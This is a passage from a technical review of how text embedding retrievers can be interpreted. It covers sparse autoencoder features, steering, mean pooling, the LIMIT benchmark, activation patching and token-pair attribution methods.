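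The second task was to predict SimLM's rankings. The students saw a query, two passages, and the features of all three texts, and said which passage SimLM ranked higher. They were right 90.3% of the time when SimLM had placed two relevant passages in its top 1,000, and 93.8% of the time when it had left one of them out. In the most informative condition, SimLM had ranked an irrelevant passage in the top 1,000 and a relevant one below it. Someone who chose the better answer would always have been wrong, but the students were right 92.1% of the time. They evidently used the features to predict the model's mistakes. However, Park and colleagues don't report how well people do without the descriptions, and the students could have compared the activation numbers alone.

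Park and colleagues had also adjusted the lists by multiplying each activation by a weight that is high for rare features and close to zero for features that nearly every passage has. In the 1960s passage, this raised the feature for financial benchmarks from 0.90 to 5.80 and lowered "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" from 4.94 to zero. The weighting makes the lists more useful for telling passages apart, but here it hides a feature that was more than five times as strong in the vector as the one for financial benchmarks. If the hidden feature's strength differs between passages, it may still affect their order.

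Features can also replace words in a search index. Park and colleagues built a version of BM25 that matches features, and it reached an MRR@10 of 0.368 with the 128-feature SAE. It did better than several word-based systems on 988 queries for which ordinary BM25 had missed the right passage. In one case, the query contains "womb" and the passage contains "uterus", but both activate a feature for the anatomy of the uterus, so such features must capture more than shared spelling.

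### Switching a feature off

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied E5-large, a general-purpose encoder with 1,024-dimensional embeddings. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features, 32 of them active at a time, on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. Its reconstructions explained 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings, more than any of Park and colleagues' SAEs for SimLM, but Shin and Kim don't report how much what the reconstructions lose affects retrieval overall.

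Many of their features are specific. One responds to the punk band the Ramones, another to rhyme schemes, and another to the number 21. But one responds to "Ajax" in three senses: the Dutch football club, a British warship and the Greek hero. It may be a mixture of three features that a larger SAE would separate, or the encoder may represent the name itself, regardless of what it refers to. The difference matters for search because if the feature is active in both a query about the ship and a passage about the club, the explanation "both are about Ajax" would be plausible but badly misleading.

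Shin and Kim steered retrieval by setting one of the query's features to zero, rebuilding the query's embedding from the remaining features, and searching with the new vector. When they zeroed the "Industrial Safety" feature in a query about updated safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators, the previous top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes in rules and permits moved up. They show similar changes for queries about a jumping record, a delayed bridge and carbon taxes.

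These are four selected queries, so they show that steering can work but not how often it does. The comparison also changes two things at once. The baseline search uses the original vector $e$, while the steered search uses the reconstruction $\hat{e}$ without feature $j$. The difference between them is

$$e - (\hat{e} - z_j w_j) = z_j w_j + (e - \hat{e}),$$

the feature plus the whole reconstruction error. One score suggests that the second part may matter. A sentence calling Mike Powell the world record holder in the long jump scored 0.8445 with the original query. After Shin and Kim switched off "Jumping Activities", its score rose to 0.8495. A search with the unedited reconstruction would have separated the two effects, but they report none.

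### Why shared features don't explain the whole score

Explaining a similarity score by listing the SAE features active in both texts can leave out a large part of the score, because features in superposition overlap.

Take two features of length 1, "food" at $(1, 0)$ and "potatoes" at $(0.6, 0.8)$. A restaurant review activates only the first, with strength 1, and a text about growing potatoes activates only the second. The dot product of the two embeddings is

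$$1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6,$$

but the texts share no feature, so the list of reasons is empty.

Training encourages SAEs to learn overlapping features of this kind. An SAE could describe the potato text with two features, one for food in general and one for what distinguishes potatoes from other food. If the potato direction also includes food, the SAE needs only one feature, which leaves room for another among the $k$ active ones. The "food" feature then does not activate on the potato text, even though the text is clearly about food. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin (2024) found this problem in SAEs for language models and called it feature absorption.

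To see everything a list of shared features can miss, write each embedding as $e = b + \sum_j z_j w_j + r$, where $r$ is the reconstruction error. If all directions have length 1, the dot product of two embeddings is

$$e_x \cdot e_y = \underbrace{\sum_j z_{x,j}\, z_{y,j}}_{\text{shared features}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq j} z_{x,i}\, z_{y,j}\, (w_i \cdot w_j)}_{\text{pairs of different features}} + \text{terms with } b,\ r_x \text{ or } r_y.$$

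With 32 active features in each text and none in common, the second sum has 1,024 terms. Most are probably small, since the average absolute cosine between two directions in Shin and Kim's SAE is 0.04. But related texts are likely to activate related features, whose directions may overlap more. The terms with $b$ can also be large when embeddings lie in a narrow cone, and the errors can contribute if two texts share something that the SAE failed to capture.

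In an example from Park and colleagues, SimLM was given the query "which pathogen depends on living cells". It ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and left the right passage, about viruses, out of its top 1,000. They attribute the error to an immune-system feature that the query shares only with the wrong passage. But the right passage also shares features with the query, for pathogens and for being alive. Multiplying the listed activations and adding the products gives about 35 for the right passage and either 29 or 37 for the wrong one, depending on whether two features with the same description count as one. These sums are rough, because the lists contain only the strongest features and use the weights for rarity, but they don't come close to explaining a gap of a thousand places.

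### Testing shared features on the original score

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, point out that an embedding can overlap with a feature's direction even when the SAE gives that feature an activation of zero. They therefore test explanations by removing directions from the original embedding and measuring how the score changes.

The Xetrieval method is meant to find more specific features shared by a query and a document. A language model writes a summary of each training document, a description of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers about it. Three small networks learn to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's own embedding. Xetrieval then runs the SAE on the original embedding and the three predicted ones, and lists every feature that is active in the query and in at least one of these four embeddings.

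In one example, the query is about Marx's account of profit and the document is about surplus value. An ordinary SAE finds shared features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval finds "Surplus value and capitalist profit", which is inactive in the document's original embedding but active in a predicted one. The Xetrieval feature is clearly a better description of what the texts have in common, but it might have little to do with the retriever's score, because the retriever computes that score from the original embedding alone.

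For this reason the removal test is important. Cai and colleagues took a set $S$ of shared features and removed everything in the document's original embedding that lies along their directions:

$$e_d^{\setminus S} = e_d - \Pi_S(e_d - b),$$

where $\Pi_S$ projects a vector onto the space that the directions span. With E5-large, removing Xetrieval's features lowered the similarity on all seven datasets, by more on average than removing the ordinary SAE's features. Keeping only the selected part raised the similarity. Features that were active in the document but not shared with the query had the opposite effects.

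This is good evidence that the selected features matter as a group, but it doesn't confirm that each one matters. The comparison with the ordinary SAE also gives Xetrieval some advantage. Cai and colleagues used the same number of features for both methods, but they chose Xetrieval's most strongly shared features from a longer list and used the ordinary SAE's whole list, including its weakest entries.

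They also tested steering more systematically than Shin and Kim did. They used 30% of the queries in each dataset to find features associated with relevant documents, then weakened or strengthened these features and searched with the other 70%. They compared the results with searches that also used reconstructed embeddings, so reconstruction error can't explain the differences. Weakening the features made retrieval worse on most datasets. The exception was Signal-1M, a collection of tweets.

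### Making the explanation exact by changing the retriever

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, avoid the problem of overlapping directions. Instead of rebuilding the embeddings, they rank medical documents by the cosine between the activations themselves:

$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \sum_j \frac{z_{q,j}}{\lVert z_q \rVert} \cdot \frac{z_{d,j}}{\lVert z_d \rVert}.$$

A feature that is zero in either text now contributes nothing, and the contributions of the shared features add up to the score, so in this system a list of those contributions is a faithful account of the score. For a query about how kidney stones affect quality of life, the features "quality of life" and "kidney stones" contribute $0.581 \times 0.514 \approx 0.30$ and $0.502 \times 0.486 \approx 0.24$ to the score of the top passage, which answers the question. They contribute only 0.18 and 0.17 to the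 score of an irrelevant passage in sixth place.

However, the SAE explains a new retriever, not the original encoder. Bouchacourt and Brison trained it with both a reconstruction loss and a contrastive loss on queries and relevant documents from CURE, a collection of 244,600 medical texts. They then tested it on five other collections without further training. The table gives nDCG@10 for the encoder BGE. The last column gives the correlation between the 64-feature SAE's activations and those that a small medical language model predicted from written descriptions.

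| Collection | Original BGE | 64 active features | 256 active features | Description quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (used in training) | 53.1 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 0.440 |
| MIRIAD | 77.2 | 68.8 | 73.9 | 0.334 |
| NFCorpus | 38.2 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 0.257 |
| Bioinformatics | 27.0 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 0.290 |
| Medical Sciences | 27.8 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 0.286 |
| Biology | 12.7 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 0.226 |

On CURE, the new retriever beats the original encoder because of its contrastive training. Without that training, the version with 64 features scored about five points below the original. On the five other collections, the 64-feature version always did worse than the original embeddings, and the 256-feature version did slightly better on two. With Google's Gemini embeddings, the sparse versions scored below the originals on all five. Readable features therefore still usually lower retrieval scores outside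 the training collection, though the title's claim that explanations transfer is partly right.

The descriptions also work less well outside CURE, where their correlation with the real activations falls from 0.44 to between 0.23 and 0.33. A simple list of each feature's characteristic words did almost as well as the language model's description, with a correlation of 0.439 on CURE. This suggests the descriptions mostly convey which subject a feature belongs to. The small language model may also have been a poor judge, since it gave a probability of 0.1 or less in 76% of cases.

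Five medical experts did much better. Their average ratings correlated with the true activations at 0.81 and gave the right answer for 27 of 30 passages. But Bouchacourt and Brison chose the 30 features from the 60 with the best descriptions, out of more than 2,000. The result shows that experts can use the best descriptions, but not how well they would do with average ones.

The features can still help find errors. One query was about laboratory monitoring for newborns who take retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The passage with the answer ranked only 23rd. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth because it had higher activations for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance, although its activation for infant health was zero. A developer could see from this that the score gave too little weight to the patients the query was about.

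### Would another SAE find the same features?

If an encoder builds its embeddings from a particular set of features, different SAEs should find the same ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes Paulo and Belrose's finding that they often don't, even when the SAEs differ only in their random starting values. A broad feature in a small SAE may also split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues (2025) concluded that SAEs do not find "canonical units", a single correct set of features for describing a model.

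This is a serious objection to using features as explanations. If two texts match on an "economics" feature in one SAE but on "wages" and "inflation" features in another, the explanation depends partly on the choice of SAE.

Peng and colleagues reply that such differences are compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. They assume that every embedding is a sum of at most $K$ features from a set of $M$, and that texts combine these features in varied enough ways. They prove that, under some technical conditions, no other set can describe all the embeddings exactly with fewer than $K$ active features per text. A set with fewer than $M$ features would need at least $2K$ active features for some texts.

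They illustrate the idea with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for both would save effort until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which would take two words, the combined one and another meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient when the scenes vary.

A real SAE has too few features to include them all. According to the theory, it should learn the most common ones first, and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two current encoders, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using 90 million texts and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

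In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs of different sizes can't start from identical values, so these matches also answer part of Paulo and Belrose's objection. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which the data vary most, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

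The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should return in a large enough SAE, and Peng and colleagues found such cases. A feature for texts beginning with "a" became harder to find as the SAE grew, because features for beginnings such as "ab" and "as" replaced it, but it returned in the largest SAEs. When they allowed the smaller SAEs more active features (a larger $k$), the feature didn't disappear. Some splitting may therefore happen because $k$ is too small.

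Their results may also explain the "Ajax" feature. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 features, one feature responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. In the SAE with 131,072 features, these meanings have largely separate features. Shin and Kim's SAE has 12,288 features, so a larger one might give the football club and the ship separate features.

The reply makes the strongest version of the objection hard to defend, because chance can't explain so many matches in spaces with thousands of dimensions. But it doesn't show that any particular SAE has found the right features. Two features can match at a cosine of 0.7, which means their directions are about 45 degrees apart. Around three in ten features of the 4,096-feature SAEs have no match in at least one larger SAE, and up to three quarters change with the training texts. The roughly 3,000 stable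 features are only about 2% of those in the largest SAE. Most of its other features are narrower and rarer, and nobody has yet tested whether they would also appear in an even larger SAE.

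## How does the encoder build the vector, and what is lost on the way?

We can find a feature in a finished embedding without knowing which words it came from or which layer added it. To learn this, researchers study the layers that produce the token vectors, the vectors themselves, and the pooling step that combines them.

### What the token vectors contain

Tehenan and colleagues examined the token vectors of three encoders (MiniLM, MPNet and multilingual E5) on 20,000 sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English. Linear probes predicted a word's part of speech from its vector with up to 0.89 accuracy, and non-linear probes reached 0.94. Non-linear probes were also modestly better at predicting grammatical relations, such as whether a word is a subject or an object. Neither kind of probe could reliably predict a word's position in the sentence. Transformers receive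 word positions as input, so by the last layer these encoders have either discarded most of that information or stored it in a form that the probes couldn't recover.

To split a whole token vector into parts, Tehenan and colleagues used supervised dictionary learning. Like an SAE, it rewrites each vector $x_t$ as a combination of a few learned directions $d_k$, called atoms, with activations $z_{t,k}$. Unlike an SAE, it also uses labels. In simplified form, training minimises

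$$\sum_t \Big\lVert x_t - \sum_k z_{t,k}\, d_k \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}(z_t, y_t),$$

where the second term is large when the activations are a poor guide to the word's part of speech and grammatical relation, $y_t$.

Many of the 64 atoms for MiniLM were easy to name. One responds to adjectives such as "technical" and "major", another to surnames such as "Wheeler" and "Fuller", and another to numbers. But training rewarded atoms for predicting grammatical labels, so it isn't surprising that they match grammatical categories. A method without labels might divide the same vectors quite differently.

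### Averaging the features

If the atoms reproduce every token vector exactly, mean pooling has a simple effect on them:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_k z_{t,k}\, d_k = \sum_k \bar{z}_k\, d_k, \qquad \bar{z}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_{t,k}.$$

Each atom's activation in the sentence vector is its average activation over the tokens, so an activation of 1 on one token out of ten has the same effect as an activation of 0.1 on all ten.

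If nouns and their roles have separate atoms, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same averages, as in the earlier toy example. To preserve who did what, the encoder would need atoms for combinations, such as "dog as subject".

Tehenan and colleagues measure how much each atom contributes to the sentence vector by

$$a_k = \bar{z}_k\,(d_k \cdot s).$$

If the reconstruction is exact, the contributions add up to the squared length of the sentence vector:

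$$\sum_k a_k = \Big(\sum_k \bar{z}_k\, d_k\Big) \cdot s = s \cdot s = \lVert s \rVert^2.$$

For example, if the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ have average activations of 1 and 0.5, the sentence vector $s$ is $(0.7, 0.4)$. The atoms' contributions are 0.70 and −0.05, which add up to the vector's squared length, 0.65. The second contribution is negative because the second atom partly cancels the first. If the reconstruction leaves an error $r$ in $s$, the sum falls short of the squared length by $r \cdot s$.

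The squared length is the dot product of the sentence vector with itself, so these contributions explain why a sentence matches itself. Explaining its match with another text $y$ requires $\bar{z}_k\,(d_k \cdot s_y)$ instead. The difference matters because an atom that is equally active in every document can contribute a lot to each document's length without affecting how a dot-product search ranks the documents.

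In MiniLM, nouns, verbs and proper nouns contribute most to the vector, and punctuation contributes far less. Among grammatical relations, subjects, objects and the root (usually the main verb) contribute most. The atoms for numbers and adjectives contribute little. These contributions measure how much each kind of word adds to the vector in general, and they also depend on how common that kind of word is. They don't measure how much the vector changes when one verb replaces another, so the large share for verbs does not contradict Nikolaev and Padó's finding that sharing a verb raises the cosine much less than sharing a noun.

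These pooling results come from one encoder and a small dictionary. The best MiniLM dictionary with 128 atoms had about half the reconstruction error of the best one with 64 (0.034 against 0.063), so the smaller one missed a lot. Tehenan and colleagues also didn't remove any atoms to see whether similarity scores changed.

### What the average leaves out

An average can't contain more information than the vectors that went into it. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) uses this argument to explain why mean pooling can lose clues about who wrote a text, but the argument doesn't show how large the loss is.

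Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, tried to measure it. Suppose one text has the token vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and another has $(1, 0)$ twice. Both averages are $(1, 0)$, although the first text's vectors are spread out and the second's are not. Their measure for a pair of texts is

$$\text{SOCM} = (1 - d_\mu)\, d_\Sigma,$$

where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the averages and $d_\Sigma$ is the distance between the covariance matrices, which describe how the token vectors spread around their average. Both distances are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the measure is high only when two texts have similar averages but different spreads.

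On 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, plain BERT averaged 0.396. Encoders made from BERT by contrastive training scored lower, with 0.193 for SimCSE, 0.029 for E5 and 0.018 for GTE. An exception was all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which scored 0.313, higher than the 0.242 of the model it was built from. Hara and colleagues found that the robust encoders place a text's token vectors close together, so the average resembles each of them. Encoders with lower scores also tended to do better on practical tasks.

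In principle, the measure should detect the loss of roles. In the toy example where the network adds one fixed vector to the biter and another to the bitten, the two sentences have the same average but different covariance matrices. But Hara and colleagues paired texts at random, and random texts usually differ in topic, so their averaged results provide little evidence about sentences that differ only in who did what.

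A low score can also be misleading. If all the token vectors of a text are nearly the same, pooling loses little, but the layers before it may already have discarded the details. And because the measure divides the token vectors by the length of their average, adding the same large vector to every token in every text would push the score towards zero without preserving any more information.

### Simple queries that single vectors fail

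Pooled vectors show some of their clearest failures on LIMIT, a test that Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things a person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza and sports cars. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two documents are correct answers. All the correct answers come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of those documents.

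BM25 finds almost all the answers by matching words. Single-vector retrievers struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100. They still couldn't get all the right ones into the top 20 when the collection held only the 46 relevant documents. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read the same 46 documents and answered all 1,000 queries correctly. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the listed things with synonyms in the 46-document version, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3-Embedding.

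Weller and colleagues designed LIMIT around a geometric argument. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and a retriever with $d$ dimensions must be able to return every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$. For each set $S$ there must be a query vector $u_S$ that scores every document in the set at least $2\gamma$ higher than every document outside it. Take two different sets $S$ and $T$, a document $i$ that is only in $S$, and a document $j$ that is only in $T$. Adding the two requirements gives

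$$(u_S - u_T) \cdot (v_i - v_j) \ge 4\gamma.$$

Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so $u_S$ and $u_T$ must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. Since volume grows with the $d$-th power of the radius,

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}.$$

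With $\gamma = 0.1$, returning every possible set of 1,000 documents from a billion takes at least 6,177 dimensions, however the model is trained. The largest Harrier model has only 5,376.

But the limit doesn't explain why encoders fail on LIMIT. The formula requires only three dimensions for all 1,035 pairs ($\log 1035 / \log 11 \approx 2.9$). The true minimum may be higher, but when Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without any text or encoder, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents. The encoders they tested have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) likewise points out that the theory doesn't imply LIMIT itself needs a large dimension.

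Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document vectors of existing encoders fixed and, for each query, searched directly for a vector that would rank the right documents first. On nearly all of the 20 datasets, including LIMIT, such vectors could retrieve more than 95% of the right documents. Real query encoders found far fewer. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries, even though all 46 documents had appeared in training. A fine-tuned late-interaction model found 99.8%.

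Wikum and colleagues conclude that the query encoder is a bigger obstacle than the geometry. Their experiment rules out a lack of room in the embedding space, but it doesn't show that the document vectors record what each person likes. Random document vectors would also pass the test on LIMIT, because with 768 dimensions, a query vector halfway between two of them has a cosine of about 0.71 with each and almost certainly below 0.2 with all the others. The failure could therefore come from the document vectors, the query vectors, or both.

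### Searching with features from the token vectors

*Latent Terms* tests whether the token vectors contain information that the usual score misses. The method trains an SAE on the token vectors of an existing retriever, using ordinary web text and no search queries. The SAE has 32,768 features, 16 of them active per token. To represent a text, the method adds up each feature's activations over all tokens and takes the square root:

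$$w_j(d) = \sqrt{\sum_t z_{t,j}}.$$

It then treats the features as if they were words and ranks documents with the BM25 formula:

$$\text{score}(q, d) = \sum_j w_j(q)\; \text{IDF}(j)\; \frac{w_j(d)\,(k_1 + 1)}{w_j(d) + k_1 K_d}.$$

The factor $\text{IDF}(j)$ is high for features that occur in few documents. The fraction grows with the feature's strength in the document but levels off, and $k_1$ controls how quickly. $K_d$ is larger for long documents, which would otherwise score higher because they activate more features.

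The table compares each retriever's usual score with its Latent Terms score. BEIR is a collection of 15 search datasets, and its scores are average nDCG@10. LIMIT scores are the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 20.

| Model | BEIR, usual score | BEIR, Latent Terms | LIMIT, usual score | LIMIT, Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (single vector) | 0.415 | 0.474 | 0.027 | 0.510 |
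| Nomic (single vector) | 0.521 | 0.526 | – | – |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (late interaction) | 0.547 | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| BERT without retrieval training | – | 0.245 | – | – |
| BM25 on ordinary words | 0.419 | – | 0.949 | – |

Contriever improves greatly on LIMIT. It also improves on BEIR, but Nomic, a stronger encoder, barely changes there. The late-interaction model gets worse on both tests, probably because its usual score already compares token vectors directly.

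Latent Terms also adds up activations over the tokens, so it discards word order and roles much as mean pooling does. But it keeps a separate total for each feature, whereas a mean-pooled encoder in effect multiplies each feature's average by its direction and adds the results, so thousands of possible features have to share 768 dimensions. Keeping the totals separate may matter a great deal on LIMIT, where each document lists dozens of unrelated things and each query is about only one.

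The scoring formula also affects the results. On five BEIR datasets, Nomic's features averaged 0.582 when scored with BM25 but only 0.381 with a plain dot product. Part of Contriever's gain may therefore come from giving rare features more weight, regardless of how pooling affects them.

Gemini 3 Pro classified about a third of the features as tied to a particular word, such as "bridge", and about a tenth as narrow concepts, such as buying and purchasing. Most of the rest stand for broad topics, such as archaeology. The word-like features could account for much of the success on LIMIT, since a token vector can identify its own word even if the encoder's training did nothing to make that useful for search. Plain BERT's low score on BEIR shows that retrieval training improves the features for ordinary search, but *Latent Terms* does not compare plain BERT with retrieval-trained encoders on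 LIMIT.

The experiment is good evidence that token vectors hold usable information that the pooled score doesn't expose. But Latent Terms replaces the original score with a new one, so the experiment isn't evidence that the original score uses these features. To test that, one could remove a feature from the token vectors before pooling and measure how the original score changes.

### Tracing a signal through the layers

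Activation patching applies this kind of intervention inside the encoder. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, used it to find out how a retriever detects that a document repeats a word from the query. They studied TAS-B, a small encoder with six layers of 12 attention heads each, which uses the first token's final vector as the embedding. A head is a part of the attention mechanism that computes its own weights for mixing information from different tokens.

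For the query "average snowfall nyc", they made two versions of a document about snow in New York. One had the extra word "snowfall" at the end, and the other had the meaningless filler "a" in the same place. They ran the encoder on both versions and stored what each component produced. They then ran it on the filler version again but replaced the output of one component, such as a single head, with its stored output from the "snowfall" version. The effect of this patch is

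$$\frac{\text{score}_{\text{patched}} - \text{score}_{\text{filler}}}{\text{score}_{\text{snowfall}} - \text{score}_{\text{filler}}}.$$

If the filler version scores 100, the "snowfall" version 104 and the patched run 103 (invented numbers), the effect is 0.75. An effect of 1 means that patching this component alone produced the whole increase.

Four of the 72 attention heads had large effects. The two in the earliest layers mostly connect the added word with other occurrences of the same word. The other two, in the middle layers, seem to spread the signal more widely. In the last two layers, the signal moves into the first token's vector. Switching off the four heads clearly lowered performance, but the heads had almost no effect on the lowest-ranked documents, so they seem to strengthen a match that already exists.

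Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, repeated the study and found that the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place. After they corrected the error, only three of the four heads remained important. When they put the added word at the start of the document, the same heads had a negative effect. A companion test that removed query words was unreliable because about 90% of the documents didn't contain the word and so didn't change. They also found that adding one more copy of the query word lowered the score in about 8% of cases when the document already had one added copy, and in 39% when it had ten. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, also confirmed that patching can isolate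 the signal, and extended the method to Spanish and Chinese.

*MechIR* (2025) is a toolkit that makes it easier to patch whole layers or single heads in retrieval models. But patching a head measures its total effect, including everything later layers do with its output. Path patching instead isolates the route from one component to another. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) used it to trace a computation resembling BM25 in a cross-encoder, which doesn't embed the query and document separately.

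Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, brought path patching to embedding models. They paired 118 gender-neutral queries with male, female and neutral versions of documents, and traced why five small encoders scored the versions differently. The difference is already present in the fixed vectors the encoder looks up for each token. In encoders that use the first token's vector as the embedding, attention then carries the difference from the gendered word to the first token. In mean-pooled encoders, it stays at the gendered word until pooling, which fits how each kind of embedding is computed.

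In most of the encoders, a few heads in the last two layers accounted for much of the effect, while in MiniLM it was spread over more heads. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages reduced the score differences, except in some of the pairs with the largest gaps, where the neutral word also appeared in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?". These heads evidently respond to matching words as well as to gender, so changing them to reduce bias could also damage ordinary search. Adding a "male versus female" direction to the heads' outputs shifted the scores towards one version or the other. Adding such a direction to the fixed token vectors shrank the differences whichever way it pointed, which may just be noise.

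Researchers have traced only a very small part of any encoder. The known circuits cover repeated words in TAS-B and gendered words in five encoders of similar size. Both studies concentrate on attention, although each layer also contains a feed-forward network that changes every token vector. There seems to be no comparable work on negation or on who did what to whom, or on any of the large encoders built from language models, such as Harrier and Qwen3-Embedding.

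## Which words make two sentences score as similar?

Activation patching shows which attention heads affect a similarity score, but someone asking why two texts scored 0.82 usually wants an explanation in terms of their words. Attribution methods are designed to provide one by dividing the score into a contribution from each pair of words, one from each text.

### An exact table of token pairs

Mean-pooled encoders seem to provide such a division directly, because the dot product of two pooled vectors is the average of the dot products $x_i \cdot y_j$ over all pairs of token vectors. If each of these dot products is divided by the lengths of both pooled vectors, their average is the cosine. A linear map $W$ after pooling changes each dot product to $(Wx_i)\cdot(Wy_j)$, and the identity still holds. Encoders that use only the first or last token's vector give a single dot product, which does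 not show what individual words contribute.

Even with mean pooling, the entries belong to token vectors, which is not the same as belonging to words. Take the texts "hot coffee" and "cold coffee" and give the words these invented starting vectors:

$$\text{hot} = (0,2), \qquad \text{cold} = (0,-2), \qquad \text{coffee} = (4,0).$$

Suppose the encoder has one layer, which replaces every token vector in a text with the average of them all. Both tokens of "hot coffee" now have the vector $(2,1)$, and both tokens of "cold coffee" have $(2,-1)$. Pooling changes nothing further, so the dot product is 3 and the cosine is $3/5 = 0.6$. Because this encoder does nothing but average, the identity also works with the starting vectors, and it gives a completely different table:

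| Pair | Using final token vectors | Using starting vectors |
|---|---|---|
| coffee – coffee | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| hot – cold | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| hot – coffee | 0.15 | 0 |
| coffee – cold | 0.15 | 0 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each column adds up to the score. The first is correct about the final vectors, but it doesn't show that the texts mention the same drink at different temperatures. It misleads readers who take "the vector at *hot*" to mean "the word *hot*".

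Real encoders mix their token vectors less thoroughly than this. But Hara and colleagues found that many contrastively trained encoders place a text's token vectors close together, which suggests that the flat first column is a realistic problem. Real layers also aren't linear, so nobody can read the second column directly from the starting vectors.

### Matching each token with its best partner

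A simpler kind of explanation shows only the best matches between token vectors. In ColBERT, a late-interaction retriever that Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced in 2020, these matches are the score. With all token vectors scaled to length 1, a document $d$ gets

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j\, q_i \cdot d_j$$

for the query $q$. BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 to compare generated text with a reference text, matches in both directions. If $x$ is the reference and $y$ the generated text, it computes

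$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \max_i\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the texts are "cheap flights" and "low fares flights", with these invented cosines between their token vectors:

| | low | fares | flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| flights | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ColBERT matches "cheap" with "fares" and "flights" with "flights", for a score of 1.6. BERTScore gets $R = 0.8$, $P \approx 0.73$ and $F \approx 0.77$. Lines drawn between the two matched pairs give a complete and faithful account of how the token vectors produce the ColBERT score. They can still mislead readers about which words made the sentences similar, because the vector at "fares" may be close to the one at "cheap" only because the layers mixed "low" into it.

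Taking the maximum also hides evidence against a match. Adding a word to the document cannot lower a ColBERT score if the other token vectors stay the same. A "not" can therefore lower the score only by changing the vectors of the words around it, and the lines don't show that change.

*MaxSimE* (Brito and Iser, 2023) uses this kind of matching to explain other models. It links each query token to the document token whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Brito and Iser report that the explanations can be faithful under certain conditions, and demonstrate them on search results from the LoTTE benchmark.

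With a mean-pooled encoder, the links can leave out much of the score. If the token vectors in the example have length 1, the pooled dot product is the average of all six entries, about 0.53, and the two linked pairs contribute exactly half of it. A method that compares cosines also ignores the lengths of the token vectors, but two long vectors with a moderate cosine can contribute more to a pooled score than two short ones with a cosine near 1.

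Training an encoder whose score consists of token matches can avoid the mismatch. In *Toward Interpretable Semantic Textual Similarity via Optimal Transport-based Contrastive Sentence Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues define the distance between two sentences as a weighted sum of distances between token vectors. The weights come from optimal transport, which looks for the way to move a quantity from one set of places to another that minimizes the total distance, weighted by the amount moved. Here too, each token vector already includes information from the surrounding tokens.

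### Tracing the score back through the layers

To get closer to the words, an attribution method has to undo the mixing. The two main methods, integrated Jacobians and BiLRP, both divide each embedding into shares, one per token. If the shares $c_i$ of one text add up to its embedding, and the shares $c'_j$ of the other text do too, then

$$e(x) \cdot e(y) = \sum_i \sum_j c_i \cdot c'_j.$$

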